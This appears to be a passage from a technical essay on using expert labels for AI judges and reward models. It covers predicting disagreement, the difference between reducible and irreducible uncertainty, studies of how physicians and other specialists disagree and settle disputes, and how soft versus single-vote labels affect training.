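If the team discarded the 200 highest-scoring items, it would remove 67 contested items and 133 that experts could have settled. The other 800 would still include 133 contested items. In 75 hours, experts could label 100 items at 45 minutes per item. A random 100 from the 800 would include about 17 contested items, compared with 20 without the filter. The filter would therefore save about two and a half hours that experts would otherwise spend on contested items.

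The same predictor is more useful for choosing what to keep. The 100 lowest-scoring items would include only 8 contested ones, which frees nine hours for questions with an answer. The lowest-scoring items might all be of one kind, such as short proofs, so the team could instead draw 100 at random from the lower-scoring half, where about 13 would be contested. Real results would probably be worse, because a predictor tested on all outputs gets some easy cases, few of which remain in a queue of items that the judge finds difficult.

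A team can also use a predictor to decide how many labels each item gets. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest assigning more annotators to items likely to divide people and fewer to the rest. If p is the share of annotators who would choose a given label, the total squared error in the estimates of p is smallest when the number of labels per item is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). Suppose a team has 100 labels for ten items that split 95 to 5 and ten that split evenly. Giving three labels to each of the first ten and seven to each of the others reduces the error by 13% compared with five each. This calculation assumes perfect predictions, so the gain in practice would be smaller.

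Predicted disagreement can raise or lower an item's priority, depending on the team's goal. Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, want doctors to check the cases where a model is most likely to be wrong. They train several models on ordinary labels and measure how much the models differ, then fine-tune copies on the shares of experts' votes to estimate ambiguity. They add the two numbers and send the cases with the highest totals to a doctor. On four medical tasks, this improved the quality of the uncertainty estimates by 7% to 50% over the next-best method. A team buying labels to train its judge would instead subtract the predicted ambiguity from the judge's total uncertainty, as BALD does.

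### Disagreement missing from the training data

A predictor can learn only from the disagreements in its training data. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so a predictor trained on it would get few examples of strong disagreement. Even with those pairs restored, Zhang and colleagues found no disputes in HelpSteer2 about how to refuse a request, although such disputes contributed to a fifth of the disagreements in MultiPref. Some patterns do carry over between datasets, since the model that found many disputes about refusing in WildBench was trained on HelpSteer2, where a choice between complying and refusing caused only 4% of disagreements.

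New disputes are harder to predict. Suppose physicians agree on a drug's dose until a trial casts doubt on it. Questions about the dose read the same as before, so a predictor trained on older labels will still predict agreement. The same problem arises when a team trains a predictor on crowd workers' votes and then uses it for specialists.

General features of a text do little to help predict disagreement on unfamiliar items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested six features across many labelling tasks and found that only length was significantly related to human disagreement, which was greater for longer texts. The study suggests that prediction requires information about the boundaries between a particular task's categories. Disagreement about medical answers is especially hard to predict, and Borgohain and Mariathas could predict physicians' disagreement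 in HealthBench barely better than chance.

A team can check for these failures by sending two experts a random sample of the items with the lowest predicted disagreement. If the predicted rate is 10% and the experts disagree on 25 of 100 items, the predictor is underestimating disagreement in this pool. Those 25 items, with both labels kept, are also the most useful examples for retraining it.

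## Why irreducible uncertainty depends on who is labelling

A disagreement predictor trained on crowd workers' votes will mark an item as ambiguous if the workers split evenly, even if every specialist would give the same answer. A specialist's label might remove that uncertainty, though more crowd labels would not. Whether uncertainty is irreducible therefore depends on what the model can represent, what information is available and whom the team can ask.

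### Irreducible relative to what

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the engineer building a risk model sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatoric otherwise. Two engineers can therefore classify the same uncertainty differently and each be right about their own model.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman agree, and give an example in which two classes overlap when a model is given only one feature of each item. Adding a second feature separates the classes completely, so uncertainty that looked irreducible disappears. But a model with more inputs needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty rises as aleatoric uncertainty falls. Similarly, a patient's kidney test might settle which drug dose is right, but only for a judge that has learned how the dose depends on kidney function.

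Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, give the example of a die roll, which is pure chance to someone who measures nothing but predictable to someone who could measure the die's starting position and every rotation. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) point out in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that this argument has a limit. In standard quantum mechanics, no extra measurement would predict when a radioactive atom will decay. Disagreement among experts is more like the die, because it has causes, such as training and experience, that a team could discover.

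Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe two schools of thought on what makes uncertainty irreducible, or aleatoric. The Bayes-optimality school counts uncertainty as aleatoric if the best model of a chosen type would still have it after unlimited data. The data-uncertainty school counts it as aleatoric only if no model could remove it, because the input lacks the necessary information.

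Suppose a drug works at medium doses and fails at low and high ones, and a team fits a straight line to the results. The line may predict about the same chance of success at every dose, however many patients the team adds. The Bayes-optimality school would call the remaining uncertainty aleatoric, while the data-uncertainty school would say that a curve could remove much of it. For expert review, the data-uncertainty view is safer, because a small AI judge may never learn to follow a forty-page proof even if mathematicians agree about it.

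Even the data-uncertainty view depends on what counts as the input, which changes during a conversation. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, the answer depends on the country. The uncertainty is irreducible given what the user has typed so far, but reducible if the chatbot can ask which country they mean. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that classifying uncertainty as reducible or irreducible is subjective in such exchanges.

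### Uncertainty that more of the same data can't remove

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty contradicts the standard measure of it. The definition, which Young quotes from Kendall and Gal (2017), is "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". The measure is mutual information, which BALD uses.

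The proof uses a hidden coin toss, J. A learner can collect labels in two places. In place 0, each label is a new coin toss unrelated to J, and in place 1, every label equals J. All the training data comes from place 0, but the learner has to predict a label in place 1.

A million labels from place 0 leave the learner at 50/50, with 1 bit of uncertainty. Anyone who knew J would know the answer, so none of this uncertainty is aleatoric, and measured by mutual information, all of it is epistemic. But it isn't epistemic by the standard definition, because unlimited training data from place 0 doesn't reduce it, even though a single label from place 1 removes it completely.

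Young resolves the contradiction by specifying which data the learner may collect, called the *acquisition class*. Uncertainty then has three parts:

- **Aleatoric** uncertainty would remain even for someone who knew J.
- **Sample-reducible** uncertainty would disappear with more data of the same kind.
- **Mechanism-reducible** uncertainty would disappear only with data from a different source.

In the coin example, the whole bit is mechanism-reducible.

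Many researchers would probably object that by "reducible" they mean reducible by some data, not necessarily by more data of the same kind. Young replies that this makes reducibility depend on the acquisition class, which is the point of the proof. Many working systems also follow the literal definition. For example, an active learning system that keeps sending uncertain items to the same labellers assumes those labellers can reduce the uncertainty.

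The exact zero is an extreme case. If even a small share of the labels comes from place 1, uncertainty shrinks as data accumulates, but the number of labels needed is inversely proportional to that share. If one label in a thousand comes from place 1, a set of 100 labels has a 90% chance of containing none from there.

### A divided crowd and experts who agree

In expert review, the crowd can be place 0 and the experts place 1. Suppose crowd workers split 50/50 on whether a proof step is valid, and the AI judge has enough of their labels to determine this split. Experts would split 95 to 5, as with the lemma, but the judge assigns equal probability to the majority calling the step valid or invalid. The crowd's votes are unrelated to the experts' verdict. The table shows the judge's uncertainty in bits.

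| What the judge predicts | Total | Aleatoric | Removable by crowd labels | Removable only by expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next crowd worker's label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Next expert's label | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

Another crowd label adds no information, because the judge already predicts the crowd's split correctly and the crowd's votes are unrelated to the experts' view. A single expert label, however, provides 0.71 bits of information about which verdict most experts support.

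If the team calculates BALD from models of the crowd, this proof step scores zero, like the necklace, even though an expert could settle the proof step. A plain entropy ranking would have put both at the top. A team that subtracts ambiguity from its scores should therefore estimate how ambiguous each output is to the people it is about to ask.

An ensemble may not reveal the problem. Young's experiment trained groups of eight small networks on a version of the coin problem in which labels in place 1 match J 90% of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.53 bits throughout, but the networks' disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end because they had all learned to give the same 50/50 prediction.

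The next table shows how the figures change as experts label the proof step, if the judge updates by Bayes' rule. With crowd labels, they would stay at 0.71 bits and 50%.

| Expert labels | Epistemic uncertainty left (bits) | Chance of wrongly predicting the next expert's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.17 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 0.08 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 5.7% |

The second label reduces epistemic uncertainty but not the error rate. If the first two experts disagree, the judge is back at 50/50, which cancels the benefit of the cases where they agree. A team that only needs a verdict should therefore buy a second label only if it will pay for a third when the first two differ.

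This is an example of a general result in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024). How much uncertainty is reducible depends on the cost of each kind of error, the way the model learns and the policy for collecting data. Since no team has infinite data, the paper recommends estimating what a realistic number of new labels, m, would achieve:

expected reduction = h(now) − E[h(after m more labels)]

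Here h is the team's expected loss if it makes the best decision it can with its current beliefs. In the example, if the loss is the error rate, one expert label reduces h by 40.5 percentage points, while no number of crowd labels reduces it at all.

Labels from real crowds usually carry some information. If each worker has a 55% chance of giving the verdict that most experts support, a crowd label carries about 0.007 bits, or a hundredth of what an expert label does. A majority vote would need about 270 such workers to be as reliable as one expert. On an easier item, where workers give the experts' verdict 90% of the time, a crowd label carries 0.53 bits, so it provides more information for the money if it costs less than about three-quarters as much as an expert label.

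Some active learning methods already choose both the item and who labels it. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) tests four of them, including ActiveLab. In its experiments, each label costs from 1 to 10 units, with more accurate annotators costing more, and the budget is 100 units per round. These costs are based on each annotator's average accuracy, which may be a poor guide to their accuracy on hard items. An annotator who is right 90% of the time overall may still be guessing on the proof step.

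### What to specify before calling an item ambiguous

A team should specify who would label the item, what information they would see and what question they would answer. The proof step is ambiguous to the crowd but not to specialists. Extra information or a narrower question can also resolve disagreement about an item.

Whether uncertainty is irreducible depends partly on the instructions labellers receive. In *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023) note that better guidelines can reduce variation between labellers, which researchers often treat as irreducible. Conversely, a system can't reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters without some way of representing it, though researchers often treat this uncertainty as reducible. Baan and colleagues therefore separate the source of uncertainty from whether it can be reduced.

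Teams should record with every label who gave it, what information they had and what question they were asked. Suppose ten crowd workers all call a proof step valid and ten experts all call it invalid. The combined votes split evenly, as they do for the necklace, but here each group is unanimous. A disagreement predictor trained on the combined votes would learn that the step is ambiguous, when the crowd has missed an error.

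### Whether the distinction is still useful

Bickford Smith and colleagues would replace the two categories with measures based on the decision a team has to make. Kirchhof and colleagues think the categories don't suit conversations with chatbots, but accept that they still matter for choosing what to label in active learning, as long as authors define them. Heiss and colleagues, for example, define uncertainty as aleatoric if more data of the same kind can't reduce it, and note that measuring additional features still might.

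Once a team has fixed the labellers, the information and the question, it can ask how much another label of that kind would help. In the example, another crowd label would add zero bits and another expert label would add 0.71 bits. This value may be hard to estimate, since the judge's outputs alone aren't enough to calculate it, but it no longer depends on which definition the team prefers.

The distinction also affects how errors cluster. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on one another, and that engineers may miss this if they misclassify the uncertainty. Suppose ten proofs use the same lemma, and a judge guesses once whether it applies and gives all ten the same verdict. If the correct verdict is the same for all ten, the judge has a 50% chance of getting every one wrong. With ten independent guesses, that chance would be about one in a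 thousand.

### Agreement based on convention

Experts may also agree only because they share a convention. Suppose a crowd splits evenly on whether a health answer should end with advice to see a doctor, while 95% of physicians say it should because they learned that convention in training. If the judge can't predict which view the physicians hold, one physician's label again carries 0.71 bits. Mutual information measures how much one expert's label reduces uncertainty about the others' views, whether those views come from knowledge or habit.

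Bickford Smith and colleagues similarly caution that a human expert used as the standard for evaluating a model may be imperfect. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses the term *ontological uncertainty* for doubt about whether the categories are adequate. If physicians can only mark an answer "safe" or "unsafe", collecting more labels won't show whether the team should have asked about something else.

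How much this matters depends on what the labels are for. If a product has to meet the profession's standards, the judge needs to learn the convention. If the team wants to know whether the advice helps patients, physicians' labels may be no more informative than the crowd's were about the proof step, and the team needs data on patient outcomes.

Labels from experts with different training are a cheaper check. If two groups of physicians each agree among themselves but disagree with each other, agreement within at least one group isn't evidence that it is right. For the lemma, a computer-checked proof could settle the matter without relying on anyone's training.

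## What expertise, discussion and added context resolve

When experts disagree about an item, a team can ask people who know the subject better, supply a missing fact, or let the experts discuss it. Most of the evidence on how much disagreement each of these resolves comes from medicine, where researchers often have several specialists grade the same material.

### Physicians' disagreements in HealthBench

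Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI answers in HealthBench met particular criteria, such as one about emergency referrals. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each pairing an answer with one of 34 criteria. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these cases.

The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variance in physicians' yes-or-no labels and the choice of physician for 2.4%, which left 81.8% unexplained. Harsh and lenient graders therefore account for little of the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

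The unexplained 81.8% of the variance includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences in quality between answers. With yes-or-no labels, the chance that two physicians differ is twice the variance of their labels. Pairs of physicians differed on about 22% of cases, so the average variance within a case was about 0.11. The total unexplained variance was 0.148, so disagreement made up roughly 70% of it.

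To look for causes, Borgohain and Mariathas used 711 prompts that physicians had separately tagged by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Tag on the prompt | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

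The tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but clearer prompts could help more than this figure suggests. The tagged prompts produced about 1,640 disagreements. If the unclear prompts had led to disagreement only as often as the clear ones, there would have been about 1,130, or 31% fewer. The tags explain little of the variation because they predict individual cases poorly, as physicians agreed on 72% of cases with unclear prompts.

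The 31% figure is probably optimistic, since it is based on the assumption that the unclear wording caused all the extra disagreement. The comparison doesn't adjust for differences between criteria, and disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, on criteria about seeking context. Physicians may have applied those criteria most often to prompts that lacked context. A second set of tags showed a smaller difference, with disagreement on 35.3% of cases where the prompt lacked enough context and 25.8% where it had enough.

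The physicians were grading answers, not choosing treatments, which may explain why real medical ambiguity made no difference. Two physicians who are unsure which drug is best can still agree that an answer explains the uncertainty well. The result therefore doesn't show that physicians would agree on the treatment.

Nothing else the researchers tried helped much to identify the disputed cases. A model using simple features, such as answer length, predicted disagreement with an AUROC of 0.58, and one using embeddings of the full text scored 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. Physicians disagreed more about answers of middling quality than about clearly good or bad ones, but the researchers measured quality from the same votes, so part of that pattern results from the way they measured it.

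The number of graders limits what these tests can show. Since 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, nearly every disagreement is one vote against one. Such a disagreement could come from an evenly divided profession or from one physician's mistake. If 45% of cases split physicians evenly and the rest were unanimous, even a perfect predictor would have an AUROC of only about 0.85. If every case split them 87 to 13, the disagreement rate would be the same but the AUROC would be 0.5, because chance alone would decide which pairs disagreed.

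No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how often they would have changed their own grades. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists rereading biopsies with atypical cells repeated their original diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### When experts agree more than the crowd

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) compared crowd workers with experts at checking whether a text is consistent with its source. The crowd workers had little screening and no special training, and their agreement was barely above chance (kappa 0.07). Two experts labelled 222 items on which language models had contradicted the original label. Before any discussion, they agreed on 75.7% of these items (kappa 0.49). On the disputed items that crowd workers also labelled, the crowd's kappa was about zero.

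Crowd votes on those items are almost no help in predicting an expert's answer, as with the proof step that divides a crowd but not specialists. However, the two experts were authors on the paper and knew its guidelines well, so some of their agreement may come from interpreting those guidelines the same way.

In other tasks, crowds and experts have trouble with the same items. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Dataset Labeling*, Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2023) used a phone app in which people compete for prizes by labelling medical data. The 426 players looked for bright streaks that can indicate lung congestion and sorted each ultrasound clip into one of three categories. Six experts labelled 198 test clips and were unanimous on only about half.

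The more the players agreed on a clip, the more the experts did too, with a correlation of 0.70. When the players' label matched the experts' majority label, an average of 89% of the experts agreed, compared with 60% when it didn't. Part of that gap is automatic, because one or two votes decide the majority label when experts are closely divided, which makes any other set of labels more likely to differ from it. The correlation is better evidence that the same clips were hard for both groups.

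Even so, a correlation of 0.70 means crowd agreement accounts for only about half the variation in expert agreement. The task may also suit crowds unusually well. The app gave players feedback on clips that experts had labelled, and 45% of the players reported medical experience. Few people could learn to check a research proof from this kind of feedback. Three authors hold shares in the company that makes the app.

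Duggan and colleagues suggest accepting the crowd's label when players agree and sending the other clips to experts. That would save a lot of expert time, since the crowd's label matched the experts' majority on 96% of clips where at least 80% of players agreed. But experts would then review the clips they are most likely to disagree about. Ranking outputs by an AI judge's uncertainty has the same problem.

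More specialised training may also add less than expected. For *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three ophthalmologists and three retinal specialists graded 1,813 photographs for diabetic eye disease. The specialists then discussed their disagreements and agreed on final grades. Measured against those grades, individual ophthalmologists had missed 24% to 25% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, and individual specialists 18% to 26%. A majority vote helped both groups more, cutting the misses to 16% for the ophthalmologists and 12% for the specialists. The comparison favours the specialists because they set the final grades.

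In HealthBench, physicians agreed no more often when they graded within their own specialty. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases the physician had graded.

### How many disagreements discussion settles

The three retinal specialists discussed each photograph until they all agreed. Discussion changed 113 of the 1,813 grades from their earlier majority vote, 97 of them to a more severe grade. The majority vote had missed 25 of the 210 photographs finally graded moderate or worse.

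A colleague could point out many of these errors. Krause and colleagues had a specialist explain 193 cases where the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the final grade. The majority had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, in 36% of the cases, and 20% were disputes over whether a mark was an artifact, such as dust on the lens. The specialists also found that the standard definitions left gaps between grades. Once they agreed on more precise definitions, many of their initial disagreements disappeared.

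Because the specialists had to reach consensus, the study can't show how many photographs were truly contested. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) did not require consensus in their study of sleep recordings, *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*. Working in panels of three, 36 sleep technologists assigned each 30 seconds of a recording to one of five sleep stages. The panels disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 segments, or 44%.

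Each technologist then took a turn reviewing the panel's disagreements online, under a pseudonym. They saw the others' votes and any reasons given so far, chose a stage again, and cited a rule from the guidelines to support it. This settled 63% of the disagreements and left 1,667 segments, 16% of the total, in dispute. Some of these might have been settled with more time, because each expert had only one turn and the first reviewer could not answer the others' arguments.

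Meeting in person can produce much more agreement. Schaekermann, Law and colleagues, in *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, brought three sleep technologists together to discuss 30 disputed segments. The technologists reached a unanimous decision on all 30, although they could have declared any segment irresolvable. The final decisions matched one technologist's original labels hardly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.02). That technologist may have been wrong repeatedly or given in to the others.

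Social pressure is a plausible explanation. While designing the online study, Schaekermann and colleagues noticed that in-person discussions favoured the most dominant experts and those who seemed most qualified, so they hid everyone's identity. The 63% figure may therefore be a better guide than 100% to how much argument alone can settle.

Nahum and colleagues' two experts also discussed their disagreements. Their agreement rose from 75.7% to 93.2%, so they settled about 39 of 54 disagreements, or 72%. This is close to the figure for the sleep panels, although the task was very different. The two experts were co-authors, however, and may have found it easier to agree than strangers would.

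None of these figures measures how often the agreed answer was right. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) could check this in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* for 25 sentences with known answers. Crowd workers decided whether each sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. They were more accurate after discussing their disagreements in small groups, while workers who only saw how others had voted did not clearly improve. Discussion can correct an oversight but can't supply knowledge that nobody in the group has, and groups that reached agreement were less likely to be right if members thought the case needed more expertise.

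### Why some disagreements persist

The 2018 study also asked members of 308 groups why they had disagreed. Some groups had discussed the sentences about people and places, and others whether product reviews were sarcastic. When everyone in a group called a case subjective, the odds of settling it were about a ninth as high as when nobody did. When members blamed a vague definition or contradictory evidence, the odds were about a quarter as high. But members gave these reasons after the discussion, and people who have just failed to agree may be quicker to call a question subjective.

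The sleep study provides better evidence because the technologists had to cite specific rules. Disagreements were most likely to persist when panel members differed over whether a pattern, especially slow brain waves, was present. Technologists could agree on a rule and still see different things in the same recording. Panels that mixed more and less experienced members also settled fewer cases.

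Sometimes the experts saw the same data displayed differently. The software let technologists rescale and filter the signals, and differences in these settings were associated with more disagreement. In the early sessions, changing the display sometimes produced agreement without any argument. Reviewers of AI outputs could have the same problem if one reads a whole conversation and another reads only the final answer.

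Some disagreements also depend on others. In the in-person study, the technologists resolved 3 of the 30 simply by agreeing on an earlier segment of the recording. Similarly, if ten proofs rely on the same disputed lemma, a team should have experts discuss the lemma once before they look at the proofs.

### Choosing context or discussion for each item

Supplying context and holding discussions both cost money, so it would help to know in advance which one an item needs. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, estimate this by asking people for a range of acceptable ratings. A wide range means that a person is unsure, while narrow ranges in different places mean that people are sure but disagree. If person i accepts ratings from lᵢ to uᵢ on a scale from 0 to 1, the two measures for a pair of people are:

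doubt = average of (uᵢ − lᵢ)

disagreement = average of [(uⱼ − lⱼ) − overlap / (uᵢ − lᵢ)]

Each average covers both people, and j is the other person. The first term in the brackets is how much of i's range j's range would be expected to cover if placed at random. Disagreement is therefore positive when the ranges overlap less than they would by chance. Chen and Zhang call the first measure ambiguity, but it measures each person's own doubt rather than how a pool of people divides. In the invented example below, 0 means the first answer is much better and 1 means the second is much better.

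| Item | First person | Second person | Doubt | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL prompt | 0.1–0.9 | 0.1–0.9 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Necklace | 0.1–0.3 | 0.7–0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Items with high doubt get more context, and items with high disagreement go to a discussion group, which writes a general guideline for similar items instead of giving a verdict. New labellers then rate the items using the added context or the guidelines.

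Chen and Zhang tested the effects of context and guidelines by having crowd workers rate 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 online comments for toxicity. The context was a sentence using each word or, for comments, the comment being replied to. Context reduced doubt by 21% for word pairs and 26% for comments among the 10% of items with the most doubt. Guidelines reduced disagreement by 22% for word pairs and 11% for comments among the 10% with the most disagreement.

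A tenth of 50 items is only five, and extreme scores tend to be less extreme when new people rate the same items, even if nothing else changes. But new people rated the items in both conditions, and only context significantly reduced doubt on the most doubtful items in both tasks. This suggests that at least part of the effect was real.

Using the same remedy on every item worked less well. Adding context reduced average doubt but slightly increased average disagreement, by 2% for words and 4% for comments, though neither increase was statistically significant. Chen and Zhang then simulated choosing a remedy for each item, which lowered average doubt and disagreement, but not significantly. Choosing remedies this way is promising, but there is little evidence yet that it works better than giving everyone more context.

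Guidelines can also produce agreement without improving the labels. One group's rule was "Antonyms (light/dark, good/evil) are similar." Labellers who follow it will agree more often, but their labels will be less useful to someone who needs to know which words are interchangeable. A team should therefore check that a new rule fits the purpose of the labels before counting the agreement as progress.

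### A pilot to measure what each step removes

The share of disagreements that can be settled varies so much between tasks that a team should measure it on its own outputs. The main risk is crediting context or discussion for changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose that on every item, 80% of experts would choose one answer and 20% the other. Two randomly chosen experts would then disagree on 32% of items. If only those items went to two new experts, the new pair would agree on 68% of them, so those disagreements would appear settled without any added context or discussion.

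A pilot can avoid this by using the same experts throughout and giving context to a random half of the items first:

1. Draw 200 items at random from those the AI judge is unsure about. Two experts label each one without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's labels.
2. After a few weeks, have the same experts relabel every item they disagreed on, mixed with an equal number they agreed on. Add the missing context to a random half of each group and leave the other half unchanged.
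3. Add context to the unchanged items that are still in dispute, and have the experts label them again.
4. For each remaining disagreement, have the experts exchange written reasons anonymously. Let both of them reply, and let them say that the item can't be settled.
5. Show the reasons, but not the final verdict, to two new experts and see whether they agree with each other and with the first pair.

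Including items the experts agreed on keeps them from guessing which items were disputed. It also shows whether added context creates new disagreements, as it may have done in Chen and Zhang's tests. The last step helps to distinguish experts who were convinced by an argument from those who gave in.

Suppose the experts disagree on 60 of the 200 items at first. In the second step, they still disagree on 24 of the 30 disputed items that were left unchanged, but on only 15 of the 30 with added context. A second look therefore removes 20% of the disagreements, and context removes another 30%. If context works equally well on the other half and discussion settles 18 more items, the results are:

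| After this step | Disagreements left |
|---|---|
| Independent labels | 60 |
| A second look | 48 |
| Added context | 30 |
| Discussion | 12 |

The 30-point effect of context has a standard error of about 12 points, so a pilot of this size can detect only large effects. The last row undercounts contested items, because two experts will agree by chance half the time on an item that splits the pool evenly. If the 12 remaining items split the pool evenly, the experts probably agreed by chance on about 12 more such items.

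The results show which remedy to use on the rest of the queue. If context removes most of the disagreement, the team should repair its prompts before paying for more labels. If discussion removes most of it, the team can turn the experts' reasons into clearer instructions for everyone. Those reasons may also help less specialised reviewers. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment*, Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues (2020) ran a test with ten eye-care professionals who weren't specialists. Those who read specialists' discussions understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis better than those who only learned which of their answers were wrong.

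At five minutes per label and ten minutes per expert for each discussion, the pilot would take about 70 hours of expert time. If the items were proofs that took 45 minutes each, with proportionally longer discussions, it would take more than 600 hours. A team checking proofs might start with 40 items, which would take about 125 hours but give a much less precise answer.

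## What labels on contested items do to training

Some items are still contested after experts have seen the missing context and heard each other's reasons. Labels on these items often go into training data anyway, usually with one vote per item. Suppose 55% of a pool prefers the short necklace answer and 45% the long one, and a team asks one person. A reward model that fits this vote closely will score one answer as clearly better, and 45% of the time that will be the answer fewer people prefer.

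### What one vote does to a reward model

In the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference d between two answers' rewards gives the predicted preference for the first answer, p = 1 / (1 + e^−d). Training adjusts the rewards to lower this loss:

loss = −[s ln p + (1 − s) ln(1 − p)]

The target, s, is 1 if the vote went to the first answer and 0 if it went to the other. It can also be a *soft label*, the share of people who chose the first answer. The slope of the loss with respect to d is p − s, so training keeps changing d until p equals s.

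With a single vote, the target is 100%, which p never reaches because that would require an infinite reward difference d. With a soft label of 0.55, training settles at d = ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. Eleven separate votes for one answer and nine for the other give the same average slope as the soft label, so they lead to the same prediction. The table starts from d = 0 and adds s − p to d at each step, where s is the label.

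| Training target | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for the short answer | 62% | 91% | 99% |
| One vote for the long answer | 38% | 9% | 1% |
| 11 votes to 9, or a soft label of 0.55 | 51% | 55% | 55% |

A second vote helps only about half the time, because two people drawn from this pool agree 50.5% of the time, which leaves the target at 0 or 1. Ten votes are unanimous only 0.3% of the time.

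Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show how a rare comparison can distort a reward model. In their example, people compare the best answer with one rival a thousand times and with another rival only once. Each comparison has a 73% chance of favouring the best answer, so there is a 27% chance that the single comparison favours the weaker answer. If it does, the weaker answer's reward grows without limit during training, and a language model trained to maximise this reward would choose that answer. They propose moving each label towards the reward model's own prediction after every pass through the data, which reduces the influence of rare comparisons.

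In practice the effect is usually smaller, because a reward model shares its parameters across all pairs and developers often stop training after one pass through the data. If a thousand pairs resemble the necklace and the model can't tell them apart, their single votes average 0.55 and the model learns that probability. A lone vote does the most damage when the item is unusual and the model trains long enough to memorise it.

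Even when the model learns 55%, it can express the disagreement only as a small reward difference, as Fang and colleagues point out.

### Four treatments of the same pair

For a contested item, a team can train on one label, the majority of several labels or the whole label distribution, or it can drop the item. The next table compares these options for the 55/45 pair by excess error, defined earlier as the gap in bits between the model's prediction and the pool's true split. The values are for a model that fits its target closely but never gives either output a probability above 99%.

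| Treatment | Average excess error (bits) |
|---|---|
| One label | 2.3 |
| Majority of eleven labels | 2.2 |
| Distribution of eleven labels | 0.08 |
| Item dropped, and the model predicts 50/50 | 0.007 |
| Item dropped, and the model predicts 90/10 | 0.59 |

Training on the majority label wastes almost all the value of the ten extra votes. The majority favours the more popular answer 63% of the time, compared with 55% for a single vote, but the label pushes the model just as hard towards certainty. Dropping the item works well if the model then predicts 50/50 for it, but a model trained only on clear pairs may be too confident.

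*Pairwise calibration* compares the share of people who prefer an answer with the share of reward models in a set that prefer it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) shows that a single model that always picks the majority's answer has a squared error of at least (1 − m)² on each pair, where m is the majority's share. The average majority was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, which implies average errors of at least 0.14 and 0.07. A small ensemble can have a lower error because its members can split between the two answers in proportions similar to people's.

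### Experiments with label distributions

The clearest comparison uses CIFAR-10H, the photographs with about fifty labels each. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained the same image network in several ways and measured its loss (lower is better) against the full set of votes.

| Training labels | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.728 | 85.7% |
| Majority label, softened equally on every picture | 0.626 | 85.9% |
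| Soft labels from all votes | 0.510 | 86.9% |
| One vote, redrawn on every pass | 0.505 | 87.0% |

Drawing a new vote for each picture on every pass works as well as using a soft label because the two have the same average loss. Keeping each sampled vote for 5, 10 and 50 passes raised the loss from 0.503 to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669, respectively. Training lasted 200 passes, so even the run with the highest loss used four votes per picture, and a single permanent vote would probably do worse.

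Softening every label by the same amount gave nearly half of the improvement over majority labels, so part of the benefit comes from discouraging overconfidence. The rest depends on matching each picture with its own votes. When the researchers shuffled the vote distributions among pictures, accuracy fell to 12%, close to guessing among ten classes.

A team can benefit from having fewer than fifty labels per item. With five votes per picture, training on soft labels gave a loss of 0.586, lower than training on the majority label from all the votes. Cycling through the five votes one at a time gave a loss of 0.565.

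Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, found similar benefits for text. They trained small classifiers on top of frozen models. Training on full label distributions instead of majority labels reduced the excess error by 13% on ChaosNLI, 16% on judgements of politeness and 32% on a set of CIFAR-10H pictures chosen to vary widely in disagreement. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI and barely changed on the others. The politeness data had fewer than seven labels per item on average.

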